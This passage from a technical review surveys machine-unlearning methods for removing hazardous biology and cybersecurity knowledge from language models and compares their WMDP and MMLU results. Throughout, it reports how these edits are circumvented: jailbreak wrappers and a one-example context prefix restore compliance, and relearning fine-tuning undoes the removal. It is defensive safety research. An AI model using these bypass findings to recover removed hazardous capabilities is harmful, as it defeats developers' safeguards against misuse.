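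Hazardous knowledge from pretraining has proved harder to remove cleanly than TOFU's invented authors. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, applied all three edits to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with these accuracies:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 44.5% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 33.0% | 40.8% |
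| Gradient difference | 33.7% | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| NPO | 45.4% | 40.5% | 49.0% |

Gradient ascent brought the biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also removed just over half of the model's above-chance score on MMLU. NPO lowered both scores much less. All three edits lowered biology by a little over two points for each point they lowered MMLU, so on this evidence they differ mainly in strength rather than selectivity. Bao and colleagues had no retrained reference for this test, so it is unclear how low the biology score should have gone.

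A model can also score low on the forget set and still show the capability when prompts are worded differently. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent with a retain loss on four small chat models, using 40,000 harmful question-and-answer examples as the forget set and medical instructions as the retain set. The edited models complied with none of the plain harmful questions in two test sets. They complied 21% to 42% of the time when the same questions were wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) not used in the training. The largest model's rate was 42%, only slightly below the 46% for a copy trained only on the medical data.

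Sasaki and colleagues' own solution is to make the model forget everything except a chosen field. They have the model generate text, train it towards giving every token equal probability on that text, and train it normally on the retain set. In the medical experiments, this cut compliance with the jailbreaks to 0.3% or less. The model loses every ability outside the field, so the method suits developers who want a medical specialist but not those who want to keep a general model.

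The effect of gradient ascent spreads a little beyond its examples. *UIPE* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on some target facts and on related ones, then applied gradient ascent only to the targets. The model's recall of the related facts fell too, but the decline stopped towards the end of the edit, leaving part of that knowledge in place. Since a forget set is only a sample of the hazardous capability, the related knowledge that remains matters as much as the listed examples.

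Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path instead of retracing its original training, and leaves its internal representations largely intact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also warns that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from these representations. Edits to outputs therefore typically leave knowledge in the model that it no longer expresses in response to the kinds of prompt it trained on.

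### Training towards an earlier checkpoint

Another way to change the outputs is to give the model a definite target, taken from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that predates the capability. Fully restoring that checkpoint would remove the capability, along with everything else the model learned afterwards. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), models learned the forget and retain sets during the same stretch of training. Rolling them back gave a loss of 6.6 on the retained facts, compared with 2.4 for the retrained reference.

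Luong and Chen use the earlier checkpoint only to work out a direction. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Shrink the weights part of the way back towards the checkpoint, which weakens everything learned since.
2. Train briefly on the retain set, which restores the part worth keeping.
3. Compare the resulting model's predictions with those of the model before step 1, and extend each difference further in the same direction.
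4. Train the model to reproduce these extended predictions, then repeat.

Suppose the original model gives a token a score of 4, the reference would give it 1, and the first two steps bring the score to 3.7. If those steps cover a tenth of the distance, adding ten times the change of −0.3 to the original score gives the reference's score without training the reference. Luong and Chen show that the first two steps cover a fixed fraction of the distance when the model's outputs change linearly with small weight changes, which is only approximately true of real networks. They report that their method agrees with the reference better than eleven competing methods do on TOFU.

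But SHIFT needs a starting model without the capability, as does a reference made by fine-tuning. If the capability came from pretraining, a checkpoint early enough to lack it would also lack most other abilities. Any knowledge already in the checkpoint is also part of the residue, since shrinking towards the checkpoint cannot remove it.

### Edits to internal activations

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Edits in this family train the model to produce different activations in response to hazardous text, without setting a target for its answers.

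The best-known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced alongside WMDP's 3,668 questions. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, and sets a size $c$. Writing $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at that layer and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model, RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2.$$

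The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer can choose the trained layers separately from the target layer to control how localised the edit is.

Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered WMDP scores while preserving general knowledge of subjects such as biology and computer science. Later papers have criticized both the size and the direction of the target. A fixed $c$ may be far too small or too large for a given layer, so Adaptive RMU, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, scales the target to the size of the original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random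 direction disturbs all features alike, and proposes moving mainly those that matter most for the hazardous text.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) makes the most fundamental criticism, that RMU collapses the activations for all hazardous text to one point, when the edit only needs to remove whatever in them helps predict the next token. A model retrained without virology would presumably still process a sentence about viral proteins differently from one about vaccination schedules, but would be worse at continuing either. Collapsing the two discards information that the retrained model would have. It may also create new behaviour, since *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that misdirecting representations can produce side behaviours that someone can control.

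RMU also leaves knowledge behind because it doesn't change the weights of any layer after its target layer. Its loss depends only on activations at the target layer, so no gradient reaches the later ones. If those layers store part of the capability, RMU disrupts their usual input but doesn't remove what they store. Further training could then bring back the capability by restoring that input, without teaching the knowledge again.

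Circuit breaking changes the activations without specifying a destination. For hazardous text its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the new and original activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), then (−4, 3) would satisfy the loss completely, as would (4, −3) or anything pointing away from the original. A second term holds the activations for ordinary text in place, as in RMU. Different hazardous texts needn't all end up at the same point, but the loss still rewards being unlike the original model, which isn't the same as being like the reference. That could explain why O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models scored even lower than the filtered ones.

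Latent adversarial training addresses a weakness that RMU and circuit breaking share, which is that a small internal change may reverse them. It trains the model while deliberately disturbing its activations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\,x,\,h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big].$$

In each round, the training program searches for the disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that does most to bring back the hazardous answer. It then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves acceptably despite that disturbance. The developer defines acceptable behaviour by choosing the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which could be a refusal loss or one of the forget losses above. This training blocks many ways of recovering the capability, but only those that disturb the chosen layers by no more than $\epsilon$. Fine-tuning alters weights throughout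 the network and can shift the activations by much more than $\epsilon$.

### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after some training and its weights before. To use one for forgetting, the developer usually fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, takes the difference $\tau$, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\tau.$$

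The assumption is that if moving along $\tau$ strengthens the capability, moving the other way weakens it.

Suppose a model has three weights, $\theta=(2.0,\,-1.0,\,0.5)$. Its hazardous skill equals the first weight minus the third, which is 1.5, and a useful skill equals the first plus the second, which is 1.0. Fine-tuning a copy on the forget set gives $(2.4,\,-1.0,\,0.3)$, so the change in weights is $\tau=(0.4,\,0,\,-0.2)$. Subtracting $\tau$ from $\theta$ once gives $(1.6,\,-1.0,\,0.7)$, and subtracting it twice gives $(1.2,\,-1.0,\,0.9)$.

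| Edit | Hazardous skill | Useful skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Subtract $\tau$ once | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Subtract $\tau$ twice | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both skills fall because both use the first weight. To avoid this, the developer can first remove the part of $\tau$ that affects the useful skill. That skill depends on the direction $(1,1,0)$. The part of $\tau$ along this direction is $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0)$, and removing it leaves $\tau'=(0.2,\,-0.2,\,-0.2)$. Subtracting $\tau'$ twice gives $(1.6,\,-0.6,\,0.9)$. The useful skill is still 1.0, but the hazardous skill falls to 0.7 instead of 0.3. This protected edit is weaker because it can't change anything the two skills share.

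Real task vectors show a similar trade-off. Sasaki and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts a harmful-behaviour direction from the weights, using the same 40,000 examples as for gradient ascent. It generalised far better than gradient ascent to the unfamiliar jailbreaks, with compliance between 6% and 12% on all four models. But the resulting models scored only about half as well as the gradient-ascent models at summarising medical questions.

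Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, treat the original training as a sum to take apart. Let $\tau_m$ be the change in a layer's weights over the whole of training. Their method looks for a forget component $\tau_F$ by minimising

$$\|(\tau_m-\tau_F)P_F\|^2+\lambda\,\|\tau_F P_R\|^2+\gamma\,\|\tau_F\|^2,$$

where $P_F$ and $P_R$ pick out the main directions of the layer's inputs on forget and retain text. The first term requires the remaining weights to do little with forget inputs, the second stops the correction from affecting retain inputs, and the third keeps it small. The update then subtracts $\alpha\tau_F$. It takes under a second once the program has recorded the activations.

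Tang and colleagues mostly tested image classifiers that had to forget a class, and their work on a 3-billion-parameter language model is preliminary. Before editing, they can measure how much the two sets of directions overlap. They say the method can't work when the forget set has no directions of its own, as with a random selection of training examples. This suggests that subtraction will leave behind any part of a hazardous capability that relies on the same internal features as legitimate science.

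### Protecting the neighbouring subject

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies the protection in the worked example as a strict rule. The method runs 2,076 harmless questions through the model, each matched to a hazardous one on a similar subject. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the activation strength at the input to certain weight matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Any change to those matrices must have no effect along these directions.

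Ronchetti makes the change in two ways. The first is gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text, through a small trainable add-on known as a LoRA adapter, with a limit on how far the loss can rise. The second needs no training. If $P_f$ selects the main directions of hazardous inputs and $P_b^{\perp}$ removes the protected ones, it computes

$$W'=W-W P_f P_b^{\perp}.$$

The first version gave these results on four open models, tested with 519 new pairs of questions:

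| Model | Complies with hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen stopped complying with most hazardous requests but could still recognise the right answers almost as well as before. Ronchetti accepts that the edit mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The edit's failure on SmolLM supports this reading, since SmolLM hardly ever refused beforehand and so had no tendency to refuse that the edit could strengthen. The refusals were also easier to undo than erased facts would have been. In a separate test, placing one harmless question and answer before a hazardous request raised the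 edited Qwen's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%.

Granite lost the hazardous knowledge, but it also lost twenty points on MMLU. The training-free version reduced both scores less, to 31.5% on hazardous knowledge and 41.1% on MMLU. Ronchetti describes accuracy on the matched harmless questions as almost perfectly preserved throughout, but this measure only counts how often the model answers instead of refusing. Granite scored 99.8% on it after losing over a third of its MMLU score, so a high score can't show that the model kept all its knowledge of the neighbouring subject.

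### Masks, pruning and second-order updates

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues deleted reserved weights, which an ordinary model doesn't have. Deleting weights that look important for hazardous text may disable the skill without removing the stored knowledge, as setting $b$ to zero would in the earlier toy model, where the skill was $a\times b$ and $a$ was the knowledge. Bao and colleagues looked for a layer that was especially important for unlearning and found that no single one stood out.

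MAPE-Unlearn uses a mask to restrict which weights another edit may change. It selects whole attention heads and neurons instead of separate weights. The small language model BERT-base has about 37,000 of these units, compared with 110 million weights. The method scores each unit by how the loss responds to switching it off, refines the selection by swapping units in and out, and freezes the lowest-ranked 90%. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, researchers tested whether the NPO model's answers differed from the reference model's. Adding the mask raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.27, with hardly any change in general ability. On Zephyr-7B, adding it to gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO changed no score by more than about 1.5 points. A masked edit seems to leave behind most of what the same edit leaves without the mask.

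One method tested on TOFU makes the model sparser by fine-tuning it on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero, with no loss aimed at the forget set. This did essentially nothing to remove the targeted knowledge. The edited model still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the reference model.

Second-order updates are the only weight edits here that calculate where retraining would have led. At the end of training, the gradients over all the data roughly cancel out, so the gradient over the retain set is the negative of the gradient over the forget set. One Newton step (a step scaled by the curvature of the loss) towards the best weights for the retain set is therefore

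$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta+H^{-1}\sum_{x\in S}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures of the retain loss and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This looks like gradient ascent with a built-in correction. It moves freely where the retain loss is flat and hardly at all where a change would hurt. The derivation assumes that training had reached a minimum and that the loss curves evenly over the whole distance, and neither holds exactly for a language model. A matrix with a row and a column for every weight is also far too large to compute, so Bao and colleagues approximate it. The errors build up over repeated edits. In their test on a BERT text classifier, accuracy fell from 84.3% after one removal to 83.5% after ten. The larger the share of the training that taught the capability, the further away the reference is and the less a single step can be trusted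 to reach it.

### Locating and rewriting facts

Locate-and-edit methods such as MEMIT treat knowledge as a list of associations stored in the middle layers. In this picture, a weight matrix $W$ acts as a lookup table, turning a key vector that identifies a subject into a value vector that carries facts about it. To find the relevant layers, researchers corrupt the model's activations for the subject, then restore them one layer at a time and watch where the correct answer returns. They next search for value vectors that would produce a replacement answer, and solve for the change

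$$\Delta=(V-WK)K^{\top}(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to rewrite, the columns of $V$ are the new values, and $C$ summarises how often each direction among the keys occurs in ordinary text.

In an example with single numbers in place of matrices, $W=2$, $K=1$, and the aim is to reduce the value from 2 to 0. If ordinary text never uses this key, $C$ is 0, so $\Delta$ is −2 and the fact disappears. If ordinary text uses it a lot and $C$ is 3, $\Delta$ is only −0.5, which leaves a value of 1.5. The smaller change protects ordinary text but leaves part of the fact in place.

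The developer must also know every fact to rewrite. A question that asks for the knowledge in a different way, such as by describing the subject without naming it, may produce a different key that the edit doesn't affect. Shankar and colleagues say that localised editing in general assumes knowledge can be cleanly isolated, and that this is only approximately true in large models. MEMIT therefore suits a short list of known facts better than a capability, which also includes the skill of combining facts.

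### Which residues could complement one another

Combining two edits helps only to the extent that they miss different prompts. Suppose each edit blocks 80% of a varied set of hazardous prompts. If their failures are independent, only 4% of the prompts get past both. If both edits miss the same prompts, 20% still get past, and the second edit adds only collateral damage.

By that standard, gradient difference followed by NPO is an unpromising pair, since both lower the probability of the same listed texts. RMU and an edit to the final layers are a more promising pair, because RMU can't change those layers. Latent adversarial training would clearly help with edits that only reroute activations. A task vector could extend the effect of a forget loss to unfamiliar wordings, if training on the retain set can then repair the damage.

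These pairings deal with attacks that use prompts, but someone who fine-tunes the weights can undo several edits in the same run. In the toy model, a second rerouting edit adds another switch $c$, so the skill becomes $a\times b\times c$. An attacker then has to turn two switches back on, which may take longer, but $a$ is still 5. A combination comes closer to the reference only if at least one of its edits lowers $a$.

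## Combining edits: order, merging and joint training

In the earlier example, two edits that each block 80% of hazardous prompts together let through between 4% and 20%, depending on how much their failures overlap. Their collateral damage can add up regardless of the overlap. If each edit lowers the model's general test scores by three points, the pair could lower them by six, even when the second edit blocks no additional hazardous prompts.

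The result can also fall outside the range. The arithmetic assumes that the second edit works as well on an edited model as on the original and does not weaken the first. A second edit that involves fine-tuning may undo part of the first, and then more than 20% of the prompts could get through. How likely this is depends partly on whether the developer applies the edits in sequence, merges separately edited models, or trains with two techniques at once.

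### Applying edits in sequence

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured the effects of applying one change to a model after another. They tried 417 combinations drawn from unlearning, factual editing and compression, most of them on Llama-3 8B. The unlearning edits used gradient ascent, gradient difference or RMU to target the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The factual edits used MEMIT, fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter to give the model new answers to 50 general-knowledge questions at a time. Compression reduced the resources needed to run the model, either by pruning weights or by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits).

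They applied every pair in both orders and defined two measures. Let $\kappa_{AB}$ be the success of an edit, between 0 and 1, when change $A$ comes before change $B$, and $\kappa_{BA}$ its success in the other order. For a single choice of settings,

$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(\kappa_{AB},\kappa_{BA}),\qquad \text{order sensitivity}=|\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BA}|.$$

Order-free error therefore measures how far the better order falls short of complete success, and order sensitivity measures how much worse the other order is. (The paper's printed formula has a minimum where its text describes the better order, but only the better order gives plausible scores.)

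For gradient difference combined with a pruning method called Wanda, the two figures on WMDP are 0.35 and 0.17. Success on WMDP means a low score, so the better order left an accuracy of 35% and the other order left 52%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report that gradient difference worked best when pruning came afterwards, so a developer who pruned first would have ended up with the 52%. The same conversion gives these results for other pairs:

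| Pair | Measure | Better order | Other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, Wanda | WMDP accuracy | 35% | 52% |
| Gradient difference, LoRA facts | WMDP accuracy | 30% | 54% |
| Gradient difference, MEMIT | WMDP accuracy | 26% | 28% |
| Gradient difference, MEMIT | MMLU accuracy | 58% | 36% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA facts | New facts learned | 100% | 0% |
| RMU, MEMIT | WMDP accuracy | 29% | 30% |
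| RMU, MEMIT | New facts learned | 97% | 96% |

Gradient difference and MEMIT brought WMDP accuracy close to chance in either order, but one order lowered MMLU by 22 points more than the other. A developer who tested only on WMDP's hazardous questions would have seen almost no difference. Testing only on MMLU can be just as uninformative. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with Wanda, MMLU was the same in both orders, but success at teaching the new facts differed by 24 points.

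Unlearning generally worked better before compression than after it. RMU worked less well on models that were already heavily pruned. The order also affected its score with GPTQ, one of the two quantisation methods, but hardly mattered with the other, AWQ. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression changes how a model encodes knowledge, which makes targeted changes harder, but they did not test this explanation. Rewriting facts, however, usually worked better after pruning. The results for pairs favour unlearning first, then pruning, then adding new facts.

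That last step carries a risk. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that factual editing doesn't disrupt unlearning by gradient difference or RMU, but their own results include an exception. When they combined gradient difference with LoRA, WMDP accuracy was 30% in one order and 54% in the other. The published scores don't show which order gave 54%. If LoRA training came second in that case, learning fifty unrelated facts undid most of the unlearning. This would fit the evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten content back.

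RMU and MEMIT interfered with each other least. In the main experiments, RMU changed layer 3 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, which could have explained this. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both edits changing the same layers, and the results barely changed. The model scored 27% on WMDP in either order and learned 98% of the new facts. They attribute the compatibility to the precision of the edits, each of which mostly affects its own narrow set of inputs. Edits therefore don't seem to need separate layers to avoid interference.

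But these experiments measured interference. A developer who combines edits to remove one capability also needs to know whether the second edit removes more of it. The new facts were unrelated to biology or cybersecurity, and the main experiments never applied two unlearning edits to the same knowledge. Two such edits may interfere more, because they have to change the same features of the model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also had no retrained model for comparison and treated a score of 25% on WMDP as perfect unlearning. A retrained model may score higher, so the order of edits that brings the score closest to 25% may not bring the edited model closest to the retrained one.

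### Merging models with opposite faults

A developer can edit two copies of the original model separately and combine their weights, instead of applying a second edit to an edited model. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for a competition in which teams had to remove sensitive documents and invented biographies from a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained both copies with NPO on the forget set and two losses that protect the retain set. The training settings differed, and one copy forgot too much while the other forgot too little.

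They judged the balance partly with a membership inference attack. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC far below 0.5 is also bad, because it means the model assigns the forgotten text such low probability that the text stands out. The competition's attack score is 1 at an AUC of 0.5 and falls to 0 at an AUC of 0 or 1. The aggregate is the average of this score, the MMLU score and a task score that is higher when the model forgets the forget set and remembers the retain set.

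| Model | Task score | Attack AUC | MMLU | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that forgot too much | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Copy that forgot too little | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged model | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

The merging method mattered a great deal. A plain average of the two sets of changes scored 0.244, worse than either copy. The successful method, TIES-merging, discards the smallest changes in each copy, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose one edit changes three weights by $(0.9,\,-0.5,\,0.05)$ and another changes them by $(-0.3,\,-0.1,\,-0.6)$. A plain average gives $(0.3,\,-0.3,\,-0.275)$, so each edit cancels or dilutes much of the other. If TIES drops the smallest change from each edit, only the first weight still has changes from both. The increase is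 larger than the decrease, so TIES keeps only the increase, and the merged change is $(0.9,\,-0.5,\,-0.6)$.

The attack score accounts for nearly all of the merged model's advantage over the copy that forgot too much, and about 70% of its advantage over the other copy. But when the organisers ran the system on an unreleased dataset, its attack score fell from 0.997 to 0.048 and its aggregate score fell to 0.487. It still came second of 26 teams, behind a system with an aggregate of 0.706. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two datasets differ. Merging apparently made two opposite errors cancel out on one set of texts, but nothing in the method ensures that the merged model behaves like a retrained one.

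The merged model also had serious collateral damage that didn't show in its MMLU score. Xu and colleagues wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of the forget set, such as what the capital of France is. The original model scored 0.88 on them and the merged model 0.35. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the merged model produced a string of sixes, apparently because the forget set was full of digits and repeating one was an easy way to lower the training loss. A retrained reference would answer correctly. Both copies had been trained to make the forgotten answers improbable, so merging them didn't give the model better answers to replace them.

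### Exact removal by subtraction

There is one arrangement in which combining weights makes removal exact, but the developer has to adopt it before training. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, start with a pretrained model $M_0$ and fine-tune a separate copy of it on each portion of new data, such as one user's messages. They record how each portion $c$ changed the weights, as a task vector $\tau_c$, and add up the changes:

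$$M=M_0+\sum_{c}\tau_c.$$

To remove portion $u$, the developer subtracts $\tau_u$. The result contains exactly the changes from the remaining portions, so it is identical to the model the same procedure would have produced without $u$. Instead of storing every separate change, the developer can keep only the merged model, fine-tune on $u$ again when someone requests its removal, and subtract the resulting change, provided that the second run reproduces the first exactly. In an experiment with 500 Twitter users, this took about 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain on the pooled data after each removal.

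The guarantee holds only because each copy is trained independently of the others. TIES-merging breaks the guarantee because the direction it picks for each weight depends on every copy, so removing one could change the direction for the rest. Simple merging also loses accuracy as the number of copies grows. Kuo and colleagues reduce this drop by fixing a random direction for each weight before training and allowing every copy to move the weight only that way. Because the directions are random and chosen in advance, they carry no information about anybody's data. When the model serves a given user, it applies a mask that keeps only the weights that user's copy changed. The method raised accuracy by 5% to 80% over simple merging, with as many as 2,500 copies.

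A developer can't do the same with knowledge from ordinary pretraining, because pretraining doesn't produce separate changes that can be added together. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the value that best fits a document. That value is 4 for document A and 2 for document B.

| Procedure | After training on both | After subtracting A's separate change of 2 | Same procedure without A |
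|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, then added | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One model, A then B | 0 → 2 → 2 | 0 | 1 |

If separate copies of the model train on A and B, subtracting A's change gives exactly the right answer. When one model trains on A and then on B, what it learns from B depends on the weight's value after A, so subtracting A's change gives 0 when the retrained model would have 1. The same dependence recurs throughout pretraining, over trillions of tokens. The developer would also need the hazardous documents, which may no longer be available or may never have been identified.

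Exact subtraction also doesn't guarantee that a capability is gone, since $M_0$ may already have contained much of the relevant knowledge. Roland and colleagues tried to get a similar separation during pretraining with their removable modules.

### Training with two techniques at once

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that two techniques can do more together than either can alone, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They first examined which parts of a model's activations an edit changes. Principal component analysis ranks the directions in activation space by how much activations vary along them across a set of texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Edits mostly changed the dominant directions, and a relearning test reversed those changes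 first, often by more than 90%.

Their explanation is that dominant directions carry features that many texts share, so fine-tuning on almost any related text pushes them back. In a simplified model of training, they derive that after $T$ steps of relearning, the share of an edit's change along direction $k$ that has been reversed is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. With $cT=3$, for example, a direction with a variance of 1 has recovered by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 by 3%.

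Xiao and colleagues found the same concentration for every unlearning loss they examined, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. If two losses mostly change the same easily reversed directions, fine-tuning that undoes one edit will also undo the other, so combining them will add little. Gradient ascent and RMU may share this weakness even though one acts on outputs and the other on activations.

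They therefore combined two techniques that steer an edit away from those directions at different stages of training. Minor component unlearning (MCU), their own proposal, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, so the edit gets credit only for changing the minor ones:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the dominant components. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique, filters the gradient instead, removing the dominant components from each weight update. Both techniques need a base loss, and the most successful base loss was MLP Breaking, which works much like circuit breaking.

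Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, fine-tuning the edited model on 80% of the forgotten questions and measuring its accuracy on the other 20%, which share as little information as possible with the rest. On cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were:

| Edit | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
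| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Accuracy after relearning is the fairer comparison, and it is 5.6 points lower with both techniques than with CIR alone. The paper emphasises the gap between the first two columns, which falls from 17.0 points with CIR to 5.7 with both. That overstates the improvement, because the model edited with both techniques starts from a higher score.

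Combining MCU and CIR still works better than it would if their effects were independent. After relearning, MLP Breaking alone leaves the model 30.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding only MCU leaves 88% of that excess and adding only CIR leaves 40%, so independent effects would together leave about 35%. They leave 21%. The pair also does better than this prediction on the biology questions, and on both subjects with RMU as the base loss. With RMU on cybersecurity, MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points and CIR alone by 4.1, while together they lowered it by 11.3. A percentage above chance isn't a count of surviving facts, and small differences near 25% mean little, but the pattern is consistent. One plausible reason is that MCU alone changes what the loss rewards without fully controlling where the weight updates go, and CIR makes up for that.

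Collateral damage did not accumulate either. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU, and the version edited with both techniques scored 64.7%, three points more than the one edited with MLP Breaking alone. CIR reduces damage by design because it protects the directions used most in processing ordinary text. Two techniques that shape a single edit can evidently avoid the combined damage that two separate edits would cause.

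Xiao and colleagues also checked that the improvement came from the choice of directions. When they removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. The combination also reduced the gap on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but it was sensitive to its settings. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 29.7% with CIR alone, and adding MCU with the chosen settings lowered it to 26.4%. The combination did worse than CIR alone when MCU removed only two directions (36.7%) or left out the average activation (35.4%).

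The test doesn't show how close the best version comes to a retrained model, because Xiao and colleagues had no retrained model to test. If the held-back questions really are independent of the ones used in fine-tuning, a retrained model would probably learn little about them and stay near its starting score. That score might be 25% or somewhat more, depending on how many of the questions a model can answer from general knowledge.

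### Adding resistance to fine-tuning

Another way to combine two edits is to use one to remove the capability and the other to make the model hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, a method of the second kind. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers inside a few weight matrices and adds layers that shrink their effect by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same.

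Training becomes unstable because the enlarged numbers amplify small changes. Suppose a weight of 2 becomes two weights, 2,000 and 0.001, that the model multiplies together. A training step that adds 0.01 to the original weight changes it from 2 to 2.01, but adding 0.01 to the 0.001 changes the product from 2 to 22. Anyone fine-tuning the model must either use steps too small to have any effect or see the model break down.

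Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed biology knowledge. They then fine-tuned several models at five learning rates (step sizes) and counted how many steps each one took to pass 60% on the biology part of WMDP.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Outcome of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | Passed 60% in 10 to 93 steps |
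| ELM | 20% | Passed 60% in 20 to 120 steps |
| ELM and SpecDef | 20% | Broke down at every learning rate |

ELM alone delayed recovery by a few dozen fine-tuning steps at most. With SpecDef added at a strength of 10,000, fine-tuning made the model's general ability to predict text collapse in all three runs at every learning rate, and biology accuracy stayed around 20% or below. Without fine-tuning, general test scores changed by a point or less. The two methods complement each other here, because SpecDef hinders relearning, which ELM can't prevent, but can't stop a model from answering a question.

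This doesn't make the combined model more like the retrained reference, because SpecDef removes no knowledge and a retrained model would accept ordinary fine-tuning on any subject, including biology. The version of SpecDef that Rosati and colleagues studied slows training on every subject, so it also prevents legitimate users from adapting the model. A model treated this way is a real example of the hypothetical one described earlier, which resists all fine-tuning but still has the hazardous information. A developer should therefore run any relearning test before applying SpecDef, because afterwards the test can no longer measure how much the unlearning edit removed. Any further edit that relies on fine-tuning would also have to come before SpecDef.

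The protection is also limited. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, someone who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, not for security against a determined attacker. A setting that is too weak can even backfire. In a separate test with harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps to pass the 60% mark at the lowest learning rate. With SpecDef at a strength of 1,000, the runs stopped after 33 steps on average with a mean score of 67%, although at least one had damaged the model by then.

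### Comparisons with a retrained model

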